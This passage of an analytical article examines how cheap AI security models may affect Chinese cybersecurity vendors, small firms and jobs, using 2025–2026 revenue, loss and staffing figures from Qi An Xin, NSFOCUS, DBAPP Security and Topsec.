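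Shi also expected AI to do simple penetration tests (staged break-ins), standard compliance assessments and basic log reviews in minutes, making them very cheap. A one-person company that sells simple tests would then face the same pricing problem as in the engineer's example, so Tan's specialists would have to sell more difficult services.

But Shi's forecast is also a problem for large vendors, which sell many traditional firewalls, anti-virus products and vulnerability scanners. Shi expected demand for these to keep shrinking because their rules and lists of known threats can't recognise new AI-generated attacks. In 2025, Qi An Xin earned 62% of its main-business revenue from security products, some of which already use AI, and only 19% from services.

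At a conference in June 2026, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 told Global Times that Mythos was a crushing blow to the traditional security industry and that China's industry needed its own Mythos. At the same conference, several Chinese security vendors joined chip, operating-system and cloud companies and infrastructure operators in a defence plan called "Rock Shield" (磐石之盾). If members share newly found flaws with one another first, small firms outside the plan will learn of them later.

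### What cheap models do not provide

Cheap models reduce small firms' disadvantage in computing power more than their other disadvantages. Qi An Xin spent 81.7 million yuan in 2025 on training a new version of its security model, according to its annual report for that year. A three-person firm could never afford that, but it can start from DeepSeek or SecGPT, the open security model from 云起无垠. SecGPT also has a small version that runs on an ordinary processor. Neither model would match Mythos's abilities, but routine services may not need them.

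Data is a more mixed case. A small firm that investigates the accountant's login can use his employer's records, which are the most relevant evidence. A large vendor can also recognise that the same intruder attacked two other power companies last week. A small firm can buy some of this information, but the seller may well be one of the large vendors.

Other advantages have little to do with the model. Qi An Xin argued in its annual report that leading vendors would benefit from customer relationships, support, certification and the cost of switching suppliers, as well as from their own data. Zhu Wenlei of Chaitin said, according to 崔 and 王, that a stronger model is not enough and that AI has to become part of day-to-day security operations. That requires access to the customer's systems, which an existing supplier already has.

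Tan's strategy of building on other companies' products avoids some of these obstacles, including certification. Cheap models make small firms more capable, but these firms still depend on the companies whose products they build on. The maker of a customer's existing firewall, for example, could restrict access to the product's data or start selling the same service itself.

### Revenue and profit

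Vendors' financial results provide a rough test of both forecasts. The 2025 figures for NSFOCUS and DBAPP Security (安恒信息) come from two notes by the securities firm 华泰证券, *Operations Poised for Inflection in 2026* (2026) and *MSS and Data Security Drive Revenue Back to Growth* (2026). The 2026 figures for Qi An Xin come from 第一财经's *奇安信：前三季度净利润亏损11.69亿元* (2026), and those for Topsec, another established vendor, come from 中财网's *天融信Q3降幅收窄 AI安全收入翻倍在即* (2026).

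| Vendor and period | Revenue, million yuan | Change on a year earlier | Net loss, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi An Xin, 2025 | 4,392 | +1.0% | 1,287 |
| NSFOCUS, 2025 | 2,541 | +7.8% | 45 |
| DBAPP Security, 2025 | 2,151 | +5.3% | 57 |
| Qi An Xin, January–September 2026 | 2,266 | −20.2% | 1,169 |
| Topsec, January–September 2026 | 850 | −29.3% | 485 |

Nine-month losses can look worse than full-year losses because Chinese customers place and settle many orders in the last quarter. But comparing revenue with the same months a year earlier is fair.

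The largest of the three vendors with 2025 figures grew the slowest and lost the most money, so size alone was not a great advantage. All three fail the profit part of Tan's test. Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reported that Qihoo 360 made a profit in 2025, but the company also has large internet and hardware businesses. These results don't show that small teams are winning, because NSFOCUS and DBAPP are also large companies, most private firms' accounts are not public, and Tan named no one-person security company that passes his test.

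Huatai Securities partly credited NSFOCUS's growth to security services, and named managed security services as one of two drivers of growth at DBAPP. This fits Tan's claim that customers want services. Qi An Xin's 2025 accounts don't support his claim that AI makes services cheaper. The company's services revenue fell by 0.9% while the labour cost of providing services rose by 14%, so labour cost about 50 yuan per 100 yuan of services revenue, up from 43. The company attributed its higher labour costs to a larger share of work for low-margin "special-industry" customers, and price competition would also raise the ratio. AI may have saved some hours of work, but not enough to be visible in these figures.

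Sales of AI products are growing quickly from a low base. Qi An Xin's AI orders rose by 223% in the first nine months of 2026, and orders for its AI SOC by 366%, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI订单量大增223%、出海暴涨139%！奇安信2026年前三季营收22.66亿元* (2026). But AI orders totaled only a little over 50 million yuan, less than the company had spent training its model the year before. They grew by about 35 million yuan, while the company's revenue fell by about 570 million.

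Topsec appears to be much further ahead. Its AI-related revenue in the third quarter was 97 million yuan, almost a third of its total revenue. But 85 million of this came from "AI-enabled" security, which could include older products with AI added. On these figures, the rest of Topsec's revenue fell by more than a third from a year earlier. Either AI products are quickly replacing its other products, or the company now counts more of its products as AI.

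### Weak budgets or AI?

Qi An Xin blamed its 2025 loss on customers' budget cuts, delayed projects, fierce price competition and heavy spending on research and services. It had also turned down some business to protect its cash flow. The timing also suggests that AI had little to do with the loss, because the company's revenue had already fallen by 32% in 2024, when security models were mostly assistants and could hardly have replaced what it sold.

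The 2026 results are harder to explain. Qi An Xin's revenue fell by about 14% in the first half and 30% in the third quarter, which would fit Shi's forecast that demand for traditional products would shrink after Mythos. But Topsec's decline eased in the same quarter, from about 34% to 19%, and a shock to all traditional products should have hurt both companies. Qi An Xin's larger net loss is even weaker evidence, because the company attributed it mainly to smaller gains on financial investments. Budget cuts remain the better-documented cause, though customers may also be postponing purchases until they know which products AI will replace.

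### Fewer people, or different work?

Tan expected repetitive work to shrink and people to keep making the difficult judgments, but he gave no estimate of how many jobs would disappear. Shi expected a clear fall in demand for people who provide simple manual services.

AI's effect on security jobs depends partly on how many alerts organisations ignore now, since AI could handle those without replacing anyone. Qi Xiangdong said in June 2024 that only 1% of companies with more than 10,000 employees had over 30 security operations staff and investigated at least 10% of their alerts. If that is roughly right, most large companies probably ignore many alerts. A company that already investigates every alert would have more reason to cut staff.

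Qi An Xin's workforce fell slightly in 2025, from about 7,570 to 7,420, based on percentages in its annual report. It cut its research and development staff from 2,536 to 2,250, while its other staff grew by about 130. This differs somewhat from the change Tan described, because the cuts fell on the people who develop products. The company said that AI, including its own coding assistant, had made research more efficient, but it was also controlling costs. Average pay in research and development fell by 18%, which suggests that saving money was a large part of the reason for the cuts. The annual report also doesn't count customers' analysts, whose hours an AI SOC would save first.

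Tan's small teams would need experienced people, who usually start by doing simpler work. If vendors and customers stop hiring beginners to investigate ordinary alerts, they will save money now but have fewer specialists in ten years. Tan suggests that universities and companies work together so that students meet real problems earlier, which could replace some of that training. But a student on a placement would still see far fewer attacks than an analyst who spends three years in a security operations center.
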